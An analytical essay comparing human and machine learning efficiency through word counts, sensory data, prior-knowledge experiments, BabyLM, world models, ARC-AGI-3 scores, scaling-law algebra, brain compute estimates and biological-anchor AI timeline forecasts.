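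Patel counts in tokens and gets a very different answer. He estimates that a person's senses take in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from birth to adulthood, or about 25 to several hundred per waking second. By that measure, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens still takes in roughly a hundred to a few thousand times as much. He doesn't show how he converts sights and sounds into tokens, and the result depends almost entirely on how much visual detail each token represents. Counts of text also leave out the images and video that many recent models train on.

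### What a count of bits leaves out

Bits measure how unpredictable a signal is, not how useful it is. Describing the exact movement of leaves in the wind takes far more bits than a parent's warning that the stove is hot, but the warning may be much more useful to a child.

Visual experience is also highly redundant. A child sees the same bedroom thousands of times, and each second looks much like the one before. LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs this redundancy. In this kind of learning, a system learns to predict one part of its input from another, as a language model predicts the next token from earlier ones. It could not learn to do this if the parts were unrelated.

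The reply is sound, but it weakens the argument based on the number of bytes. If regularities are what matter, a learner may get most of the benefit from a small fraction of the footage, and further hours in the same room will add little. LeCun himself proposes systems that predict an abstract description of a scene rather than every pixel, and that ignore details nobody could have predicted. If those systems learn better, many of the bits he counted were useless to the learner.

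Children also choose much of what they take in, so they can look for information they lack. They turn towards a noise, or pick up an unfamiliar object and ask what it is called. Ordinary pre-training does not select text according to what the model has already learned. Frank suggests that children may learn efficiently partly because their language is social and interactive, and he sees training on human feedback as a step in that direction for models. A hundred words in answer to a child's question may teach more than a much longer passage the child overhears, but a count of words or bits gives each one equal weight.

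### Blind, deaf and deafblind people

The most direct objection to the sensory argument is that people who lack a major sense are as intelligent as everyone else. Patel argues from this that the billions of sensory tokens are not what makes people smart. People blind from birth receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation. If the quantity of data were the main source of human intelligence, they should be far behind in reasoning and general knowledge, but they are not.

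Patel cites no studies, but his conclusion about raw quantity seems right. The share of the total that a blind child misses is less certain. Some people put vision at more than 99% of all sensory data, while the 2026 recalculation includes a guess that the other senses together might add about as much as vision. If so, a blind child still gets about half the total, and the argument is much weaker.

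The senses also overlap in what they teach. A blind child can learn the shape of a cup by holding it and the size of a room by walking and listening, which a model trained only on text cannot do. Losing one sense may therefore remove many bits but few of the facts about objects, space and other people. The case of blind people is good evidence against using bit counts to measure how much people learn, but weaker evidence that the senses contribute little.

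Deafblind people provide a harder test because they lack the two senses that carry most information over a distance, but many lost sight or hearing after birth. Helen Keller, the best-known example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. She later learned language through touch from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. Her case shows how much a person can learn through a narrow channel, but she also had early sight and hearing and years of individual teaching, which a data count doesn't include.

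Patel notes that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. A deaf child has to look at someone to see what they sign, and so misses much of what a hearing child would overhear. Such children still become fluent if the people around them sign. People evidently don't need the average amount of language to reach ordinary competence, so the gap between people and models is wider than the average suggests. Similarly, a child at the lower bound of Frank's comparison has heard only about 6 million words by the age of five but can still learn the rules of a new board game.

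A child seems able to manage with a fraction of the usual number of words, provided they come early enough and in a form the child can perceive. Many deaf children, however, have hearing parents who don't sign, and some get very little language they can understand in their early years. Those who meet their first full language late can have lasting difficulties with it, especially with grammar. A word total at age 12 doesn't show when the words came or whether the child could perceive them.

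### From the word gap to the learning algorithm

The gap in words remains large under every assumption in the first table. This doesn't establish that the brain has a learning algorithm hundreds of thousands of times more efficient, because several explanations would produce the same word count. The brain may learn better from each word. A child may also start with useful structure that evolution provided, connect words to things already familiar from the senses, or get the right words at the right moment.

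Some of the gap also exists because developers have mostly tried to save compute rather than text. Kim and colleagues' ensembles cut the text needed by a factor of 3.75, which is small compared with a ratio of 270,000, but that saving came from only a modest search for ways to use less data.

Researchers therefore can't use the word gap to settle the dispute between those who expect one powerful discovery and those who think the missing method is far away. If most of a child's advantage comes from prior knowledge or experience, copying the brain's learning algorithm would give a model only part of that advantage. To measure how large that part is, researchers have to hold the input fixed and change what the learner knows at the start, or train models on as few words as a child hears.

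## Experiments on prior knowledge and small training sets

A person starting an unfamiliar video game already knows that ladders are for climbing, spikes hurt, and a key probably opens a door. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by preventing players from using it.

### Games without the usual clues

In their game, a small figure has to fetch a key and reach a door without touching enemies or spikes. For each version, 120 people played without being told the goal. The versions below have the same layout and rules and differ only in their pictures.

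| Change to the pictures | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures that look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Textured space, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
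| Decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All clues about objects hidden at once | over 20 minutes | 40 |

Very general knowledge mattered most. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were, or couldn't assume that similar things behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key. In the last version they moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, and the average time of 20 minutes may well understate the difficulty.

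The altered pictures might have been harder for any player to make sense of. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent that also seeks out situations it can't yet predict, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the meaning of objects, their positions or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its neural network is built to treat similar patches of an image in the same way, which gives the agent some prior knowledge too.

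In a first test with this smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. Hiding the clues reduced the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. In the larger game, hiding everything slowed people about 11-fold. Knowledge of this kind makes a large difference, a factor of ten or so, but this is far less than the whole gap. However, people still had much other knowledge, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves the figure left. The agent was also weak by later standards.

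Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, human players saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and walked straight to her. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it found prizes hidden elsewhere.

### A program with human-like assumptions

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the opposite experiment and gave a program called EMPA some of what people know. They compared it with 300 people on a set of 90 simple video games. All players saw plain coloured blocks, so they could not tell what anything was from how it looked.

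EMPA assumes that a game contains several classes of object, that objects of one class behave alike, and that things happen when objects touch. Each possible set of rules is a short description in a language for writing games. After every step, the program updates the probability of each description θ:

p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ) · p(θ)

It then plans a route to a pair of objects that it has never observed touching, because that contact will reveal the most about the rules. Once it has learned how to win, it tests plans in a simulation based on the most probable description.

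With ten classes of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible descriptions. If each observation rules out half of the remaining candidates, and so provides one bit of information, 125 observations are enough to leave only one. A neural network that learns from pixels, without assumptions that restrict the possibilities in this way, must learn far more.

Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels a player completed by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 of them. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while Double DQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two and never solved the rest.

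The comparison gave EMPA two advantages. The program received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to interpret an image, and the researchers used games written in the same language as its hypotheses. They acknowledge that the method may not work as well where the world fits its assumptions less closely. The experiment is good evidence that the right assumptions can replace a lot of practice, but people wrote these assumptions by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how a machine could acquire them.

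Some people argue that evolution supplied such assumptions, and that a fair comparison would count billions of years of evolution as the brain's pre-training. Patel answers in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning. His argument rules out inheriting anything like a full set of trained parameters, but people could still inherit assumptions like EMPA's, which take up very little space because the program considers only 14 kinds of interaction between objects.

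### A contest with a child's word count

The BabyLM contest restricts language models' training text to what a child might hear, using a word limit based on recordings of families. In *Call for Papers*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) set up one track with 10 million words, one with 100 million, and a third in which entrants could choose their own text and add other data, such as images. They scored the models on grammar and language understanding.

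The first round drew over 30 entries. The winners built on LTG-BERT, a Transformer that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Training on shorter passages and distilling from a teacher model also worked well.

Many teams tried curriculum learning, in which a model reads easy text before hard text, roughly as a child does. Most of these attempts failed, and a few brought modest improvements. This counts against the idea that children learn quickly mainly because they hear simple language first. It is weaker evidence on whether children benefit when parents adjust what they say to what the child has just understood, since a fixed order of texts can't adjust to the learner.

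*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the best of the second round's 31 entries was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. In the track with images, no entry beat the organisers' own baseline models, so adding pictures did not yet help models in the way that sight may help children. Scores also rose strongly with training compute, so some of the teams' data efficiency came from extra computation, as it did with the ensembles of Kim and colleagues. For the 2025 round, the organisers limited training to ten passes through the text.

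The contest shows that a model can learn much of English grammar from 100 million words, without a child's senses or a brain's learning rule. So the ratio of words models take in to words children take in, which can be 100,000 or more, is a poor measure of how much text a model needs for grammar. However, a twelve-year-old can do many things that no BabyLM entry can, and the tests mostly leave out general knowledge and long reasoning, where a model trained on trillions of words has its greatest advantage over a small one.

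### Practice inside a learned model

An agent can also learn more from each experience by practising in a learned model of its environment, called a world model. The agent first acts in the real environment and records its observations, actions and rewards. A neural network learns from these records to predict the next situation and reward, and this network serves as the world model. The agent then tries out actions in it and learns from the predicted results, so a few real steps can support a lot of practice. If the world model is wrong, though, the agent may learn tricks that don't work in the real environment.

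Wang and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *EfficientZero V2*. Before each move, their agent considers a limited number of possible actions and spends most of its simulations on the promising ones. It also returns to old moves and works out what it would do now, using its improved model. They tested it on 26 Atari games with 100,000 actions each, about two hours of play. The usual score is

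(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so a random player gets 0 and the human tester gets 1. The agent's mean was 2.43 and its median 1.29, but it did worse than the human on 11 of the 26 games. Very high scores on a few games pull up the mean.

Two hours of experience is therefore often enough on these games for an agent that starts with no knowledge of objects or keys. The human testers had also practised each game for about two hours, so the comparison is fairly even in practice time. The agent did especially badly on some games with rare rewards and a lot to explore, where a person gains most from guessing what a key is for.

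In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, using recordings of people playing the building game Minecraft. Dreamer 4 learned a model of the game from about 2,500 hours of video and then practised entirely inside that model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds, which takes a long chain of steps, without practising in the real game. Earlier agents that copied human players did much worse with 100 times as much data. The world model also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements. Still, Dreamer 4 found diamonds in fewer than 1% of its hour-long games, and 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play.

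Imagined practice takes extra compute. In DreamerV3, an earlier version, each imagined sequence lasts 15 steps. If the agent starts 100 such sequences from each remembered moment, it takes 1,500 imagined steps for every real one, and it also has to train the world model. The extra compute is well worth using for a robot that can break things or a laboratory experiment that takes days. Imagined practice is less useful for school maths, because a program can check millions of real attempts with little compute. This may be one reason developers of language models have mostly trained on real attempts. If matching human sample efficiency requires methods like these, models may need less data but more compute to train.

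### One example or hundreds of experts

Trained language models can learn some things very quickly. A large model can often use an unfamiliar programming library correctly as soon as it has read the instructions, which is an example of in-context learning. It is fairer to compare an adult reading the same page with this model than with an untrained network, because the adult has years of experience and the trained model has the equivalent in text. The gap between human and model also looks much smaller in this comparison.

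ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles published in 2019, tests this more formally. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026.

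Some of this success may come from training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced a successor to these puzzles, describes how a developer could generate millions of similar ones, have a model solve them and train it on the successful reasoning. As evidence that something like this happened, the paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the right colours for the numbers in a puzzle, although the prompt never mentioned ARC-AGI or its colour code. This suggests that the model's training included many such puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

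Patel thinks pre-training can't explain away the gap, because pretrained models still learn new skills very inefficiently. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes. Some specialise in turning old documents into polished Word files. He points out that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. During reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

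He makes a similar point about driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours. He estimates that self-driving cars rely on at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if we add the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Driving for a thousand times as many hours at 30 miles an hour would cover about 2.8 billion miles, so the claim is plausible if we count everything a large fleet records, though developers needn't train on all of it. Also, no one has built a general learner that can drive after 16 years of varied experience and 20 hours of lessons.

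The number of experts a company hires is weak evidence of how many examples a model needs. A company that wants to sell a product pays to make it reliable in thousands of unusual cases, and buying more examples may be cheaper than inventing a method that needs fewer. Patel himself notes that developers can accept enormous waste in training, because a skill learned once can be used in billions of conversations. A better test would be to give one pretrained model 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples of a skill and compare it at each step with people who have seen the same examples.

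His argument is stronger for skills that take weeks to acquire. In-context learning works best when the new task resembles something in the training data, and it lasts only as long as the information stays in the model's input, whereas a person who has spent a month in a new job keeps what they learned there. Developers still mostly give models lasting skills through further training, which requires large numbers of examples and attempts.

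### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how quickly people and models learn unfamiliar games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player what the goal is or what the controls do. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and goals, much like those built into EMPA. The foundation says people can solve every game, by which it means that at least two out of ten testers finished each one on their first encounter.

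The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the number taken by a roughly average player among those who completed the level. If the human took 10 actions and the model took 100, the model scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the model scores zero on any level it doesn't finish.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup that retains the model's reasoning |
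|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September results, which were records at the time. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models from different companies. If a model finished every level with the same efficiency, a score of 62.7% would mean it used about 26% more actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, presumably in the higher-scoring setup.

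In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for a setup in which the model also keeps its earlier reasoning and the software condenses long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game where no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting general settings that are open to all users and were not developed for the benchmark. That seems reasonable, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly. But the model's parameters were the same in both tests, so a large part of the difference comes from memory rather than a better way of learning.

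*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two are closely related, because a player who hasn't understood the rules wastes moves, but the number of moves also depends on planning, since two players who understand a game equally well can take routes of different lengths. Perception may matter too. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that it isn't the main obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers gave the model a hand-built set of tools and instructions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception, not planning, governs the results. The jump doesn't settle the question, because the tools may have made the grid easier to read.

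The scoring rule doesn't count thinking between moves. Astra's run in the standard setup cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, most of which a person can solve in a few minutes. More thinking was also cheaper overall. At a medium setting, Astra needed many more moves, so it scored only 38.6% and cost $48,090. Like EfficientZero V2, Astra substituted computation for experience. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. EMPA worked in a similar way, but Astra's developers hadn't given it a language made for these games.

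The ARC-AGI-3 score starts from the first move, so it leaves out what the model learned beforehand. Claude Opus 5 was the first leading model whose developers could have known the benchmark's format while they trained it. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have used similar puzzles, though nobody outside the company knows. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. People in Dubey and colleagues' experiment also did far worse when a game no longer looked like ones they knew.

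## Brain size, brain computation and energy as yardsticks

The human brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and outsiders guess that the largest models of 2026 have 5 to 10 trillion. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, people may need fewer words than models do to learn language simply because they learn with a bigger network. Researchers have also converted the brain's activity into floating-point operations (FLOP), and some have used the result to forecast when AI will match people. These comparisons depend on the rate used to convert between brains and machines, and for computation alone the plausible rates differ by a factor of 10,000.

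### A huge network with little data

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues from network size. Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, so a developer who has plenty of text and wants to save compute trains a fairly small model on a lot of text. Evolution faced a different constraint, because an animal can't live for thousands of years to gather more experience, while a bigger brain mainly requires more food. On this view, evolution therefore produced a learner with an enormous network and very little data. A 12-year-old has about a million synapses for every word heard, while Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 training tokens.

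Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests how such a learner might work, starting from an effect called grokking. A small network first memorises the answers to a set of arithmetic problems and fails on new ones. If training continues long after that, with weight decay shrinking the parameters, the network sometimes switches to a general method and solves the new problems too. Gwern suspects that a network with far more parameters than its data seem to need could make a similar switch on a much larger scale, provided the learning rate repeatedly swings very high. Much like a child, it would remember few details and do badly for a long time before it improved.

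Gwern proposes training a model with over 10 trillion parameters, and possibly over 100 trillion, for relatively few steps. If he is right, the model should do unusually well on arithmetic and on images designed to fool neural networks. He calls the idea speculative and notes that grokking can take hours even with a toy dataset. He also uses the idea to explain why people sleep, forget their early childhood and develop in stages. It's easy to fit one idea to many known facts, so the training run would be much better evidence than these explanations.

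### What unlimited size would buy

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that size can't account for much of the gap. He gives only the result, but the algebra is short. It starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

With a fixed compute budget, N × D is constant, so 1% more parameters means about 1% less text. The first change lowers the parameter penalty by about α percent and the second raises the text penalty by about β percent. At the best split, these effects cancel:

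α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

so A/N^α = (β/α) · B/D^β

The two penalties therefore add up to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. If N becomes infinite, the parameter penalty disappears, and a smaller amount of text, D′, gives the same loss when

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is about 8.5-fold, which Patel rounds to 10. With the exponents refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, it is 7.1-fold. The same formula, with the refitted exponents, gives the saving for models of finite size:

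| Model size, compared with the compute-optimal model | Reduction in text for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.5-fold | 2.9 times as much |
| 20 times larger | 4.1-fold | 4.8 times |
| 100 times larger | 5.3-fold | 19 times |
| Infinite | 7.1-fold | Infinite |

The second row matches Patel's comparison of a model with 5 trillion parameters to a brain with 100 trillion synapses. Qwen3 trained on about 270,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard. A fourfold reduction in training words would still leave a ratio of about 65,000.

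If we put the brain's numbers (100 trillion parameters and 100 million words) into the refitted formula, it predicts a loss of 1.82 + 0.01 + 2.21, or about 4.0. A model with that loss would typically give the right token a probability of about one in 57, compared with one in seven for Chinchilla. Almost all of its avoidable loss comes from too little text, so adding parameters would hardly help.

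Patel's claim that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result is true for values near the measured ones but not in general. If both exponents were 0.1, infinite size would cut the text needed by a factor of 1,024. The calculation also assumes that the architecture and training recipe stay the same and that the law holds far outside the range where anyone has tested it. The largest model that Hoffmann and colleagues used for the fit had 16 billion parameters, about one six-thousandth of 100 trillion. The recipe clearly matters, because in Kim and colleagues' experiments on a small fixed corpus, larger models did worse until the researchers greatly increased weight decay.

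Patel's argument is therefore a good one against the claim that ordinary language models would learn like children if developers simply made them bigger. It doesn't refute Gwern's proposal, which changes the method. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", and Gwern's hypothesis is one guess about how a learner could reach that curve.

Size may explain more when a model is too small. According to the refitted formula, a model about seven times smaller than the compute-optimal one can't reach the same loss, however much text it is trained on. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* applies this to self-driving cars. A Tesla computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has room for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, less than a thousandth of the brain's synapse count. That might be one reason 10 billion miles of supervised driving haven't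 been enough, although nobody has shown that driving follows the same law as text.

Byrnes doubts that a bigger computer would be enough, but the post's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving.

### Whether a synapse is worth a parameter

A synapse might do more than a parameter. In one experiment, researchers needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single brain cell. But they didn't try the reverse, so we don't know how many brain cells it would take to imitate an artificial network. Much of what the cell does may also be irrelevant to thinking. Similarly, an accurate physical model of a transistor has 22 parameters, although in a computer the transistor only has to switch on and off.

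Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that a synapse stores much less than a parameter does. He first estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or about a thousandth of a bit for each of its 100 trillion synapses. As one check, he calculated that reaching this total would mean permanently storing 100 bits a second for 25 years, which already seemed high to him. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which is still only about a hundredth of a bit per synapse.

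The brain might need so many synapses because it can't reuse them the way a computer reuses numbers. An image-recognition network can apply the same edge-detecting parameters to every part of a picture, while the visual cortex probably has to learn edge detection separately for each part of the visual field. Byrnes also suggests that spare capacity helps a learner keep track of many hypotheses, most of them false, until the evidence favours one. If so, a large network would be useful for learning even if what it learned would fit in a small one.

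A raw count of parameters or synapses is a poor guide to ability. Byrnes estimates that a chess network with fewer than 50 million parameters can beat any human player, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. That network can only play chess, but GPT-3 is more general and still has about 570 times fewer parameters than the human brain has synapses. Gwern finds it puzzling that such a small model can do so much, and asks what the rest of the brain's synapses are for.

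### How much the brain computes

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the computing power needed. He gives most weight to counting signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If modelling one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the total is

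low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP per second

high: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP per second

The second approach takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already imitate, such as part of the visual system, and scales up to the whole brain. Another uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and at body temperature the brain's 20 watts would be enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Carlsmith also briefly considers how much information moves around the brain.

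He concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. He is estimating how much would be sufficient, not the minimum, and he doesn't claim that the brain performs operations like these. The estimate also assumes enough memory, fast access to it, and the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. A single data-centre chip can already perform about 10^15 low-precision operations a second.

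Byrnes thinks Carlsmith was too cautious and puts the upper limit at about 10^14. One reason is that imitating a machine in detail takes far more computation than doing the same job directly. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A nearly perfect imitation needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, but rougher imitations that played the same games ran on PCs at 25 megahertz. Similarly, a program that uses the brain's methods may need much less computation than one that imitates brain cells, but nobody yet knows which of the brain's details are safe to leave out.

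### A lifetime of computation

A person aged 32 has lived for about 10^9 seconds. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it has performed about 10^24 FLOP by that age. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25.

| Assumed rate of the brain, in FLOP per second | Total after 10^9 seconds | GPT-3's training compute, compared with this total | GPT-4's training compute, compared with this total |
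|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 30 times as much | 2,000 times as much |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 3 times | 200 times |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | A third | 20 times |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | Less than a hundredth | A fifth |

If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, training GPT-4 took 20 times as much computation as a brain performs in 32 years. Yet GPT-4 was much worse than most adults at learning a new job. We could conclude that the brain's methods are at least 20 times as efficient as those used to train GPT-4. Much better methods would then be possible, because the brain already uses them.

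The brain proves that a system running on 20 watts can learn what people learn within a human lifetime. That system starts with whatever structure evolution provided, has a body and lives among other people, so its success doesn't show that a program without those advantages could do the same. We also can't use the brain to work out how much compute better methods could save, because the figures in the table are consistent with anything from a 2,000-fold gap to no gap.

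The other reading is that we can learn little about language models from the comparison, and the figures for GPT-3 support this. If we assume the same rate of 10^15 for the brain, training GPT-3 took a third of a lifetime's computation, but that doesn't make it a third as capable as an adult. As with the word counts, a single ratio can't compare the efficiency of two learners that have learned such different things.

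Even if we accept the 20-fold gap, it isn't large for this field. If methods improve threefold a year, they gain a factor of 20 in less than three years. The brain is a much better argument for large savings in data than in compute, unless its true rate of computation is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

### Forecasts anchored to the brain

The best-known attempt to turn such numbers into dates is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made several guesses about the compute required, known as biological anchors. One was based on all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. According to Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, the "neural net anchors" influenced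 the result most. For these, Cotra assumed a model that runs on about as much computation as a brain and estimated how much training it would need.

The training estimate depended partly on how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Each training example takes far more computation if that takes months, as with a research project, than if it takes seconds. Cotra then projected how spending would grow, chips would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

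In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. His essay is an imaginary conversation that begins in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used a comparison with the brain to predict strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that knowing how much computation the brain does is very little help in predicting when people will discover how to build AI, since a new method could need a very different amount of computation. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method as a way to set limits on plausible dates.

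In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her forecast earlier, giving a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had previously given 15% by 2036. Her main reason, which had nothing to do with the brain, was that she had decided AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to count, and that such a model might not need expensive training on long tasks. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly 10.

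Cotra's estimate of software progress turned out to matter more. She started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, but assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with Epoch AI's later estimates that methods improve threefold and compute grows 3.6-fold each year. Together, Epoch's estimates imply that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, compared with about 3.6-fold under Cotra's assumptions.

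Over ten years, progress of 30% a year makes methods about 14 times as efficient, while a threefold gain each year makes them 59,000 times as efficient. According to the blog, transformative AI would take about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute. At constant rates, effective compute would grow by that much in 22 years with Cotra's growth rate and in 12 years with the later one. When John Crox put Epoch AI's rates into an updated version of the model in 2025, the model's forecast date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

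The corrected date agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but this doesn't yet show that the method works, because the date is still a forecast and those forecasters have seen the same trends. The threefold rate is also uncertain. It may depend on larger training runs, but that matters less here because the model assumes that compute keeps growing.

The correction also shows that the brain estimate had little effect on the forecast date. Moving from one end of Carlsmith's main range to the other, a difference of four orders of magnitude, shifts the date by about seven years at Cotra's growth rate and about four at the faster rate. Astral Codex Ten notes that the forecast barely changes if we keep only the most plausible anchor. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the brain is a poor guide to the date and that AI would come sooner than Cotra expected. But he also expected a new kind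 of method to invalidate the calculation. According to Astral Codex Ten, that hasn't happened, and progress has mostly followed measurable trends.

A reader of Cotra's update raised a different problem, which follows from the argument about size. If the brain grew large because experience was scarce, a developer with plenty of data could match it with a much smaller model. The brain's size would then be a poor estimate of what AI needs, because it would reflect how little experience an animal gets in its lifetime.

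### One graphics card

Byrnes draws a much bolder conclusion from the brain's computation. In his 2023 essay, he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. This assumes that people have already found the right algorithm and spent a few years improving it. The card performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, close to his limit for the brain. It can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, enough to go through the 10 gigabytes of knowledge in his first estimate 100 times a second. His revised limit of 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in the card's memory, but he kept the forecast.

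*Foom & Doom 1* extends the claim to training. A person needs about 20 years of brain activity to become a competent engineer, so training takes only about 20 times as much computation as one year of work. Karnofsky has put the ratio for AI models at several hundred million. Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP per second is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. A single card would need about 20 years to do this, but a thousand could finish in about a week if the work divides neatly among them.

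*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that learners usually save data by using more compute, for example on world models or synthetic text. Making a network larger also saves data, but it takes more total compute to reach the same loss, as the table above shows. The post therefore predicts that human-like learning will take more training compute than today's leading models, and its guess is that one consumer graphics card falls short by at least a factor of 1,000. There are exceptions, such as training on cellular automata, but their measured gains are small.

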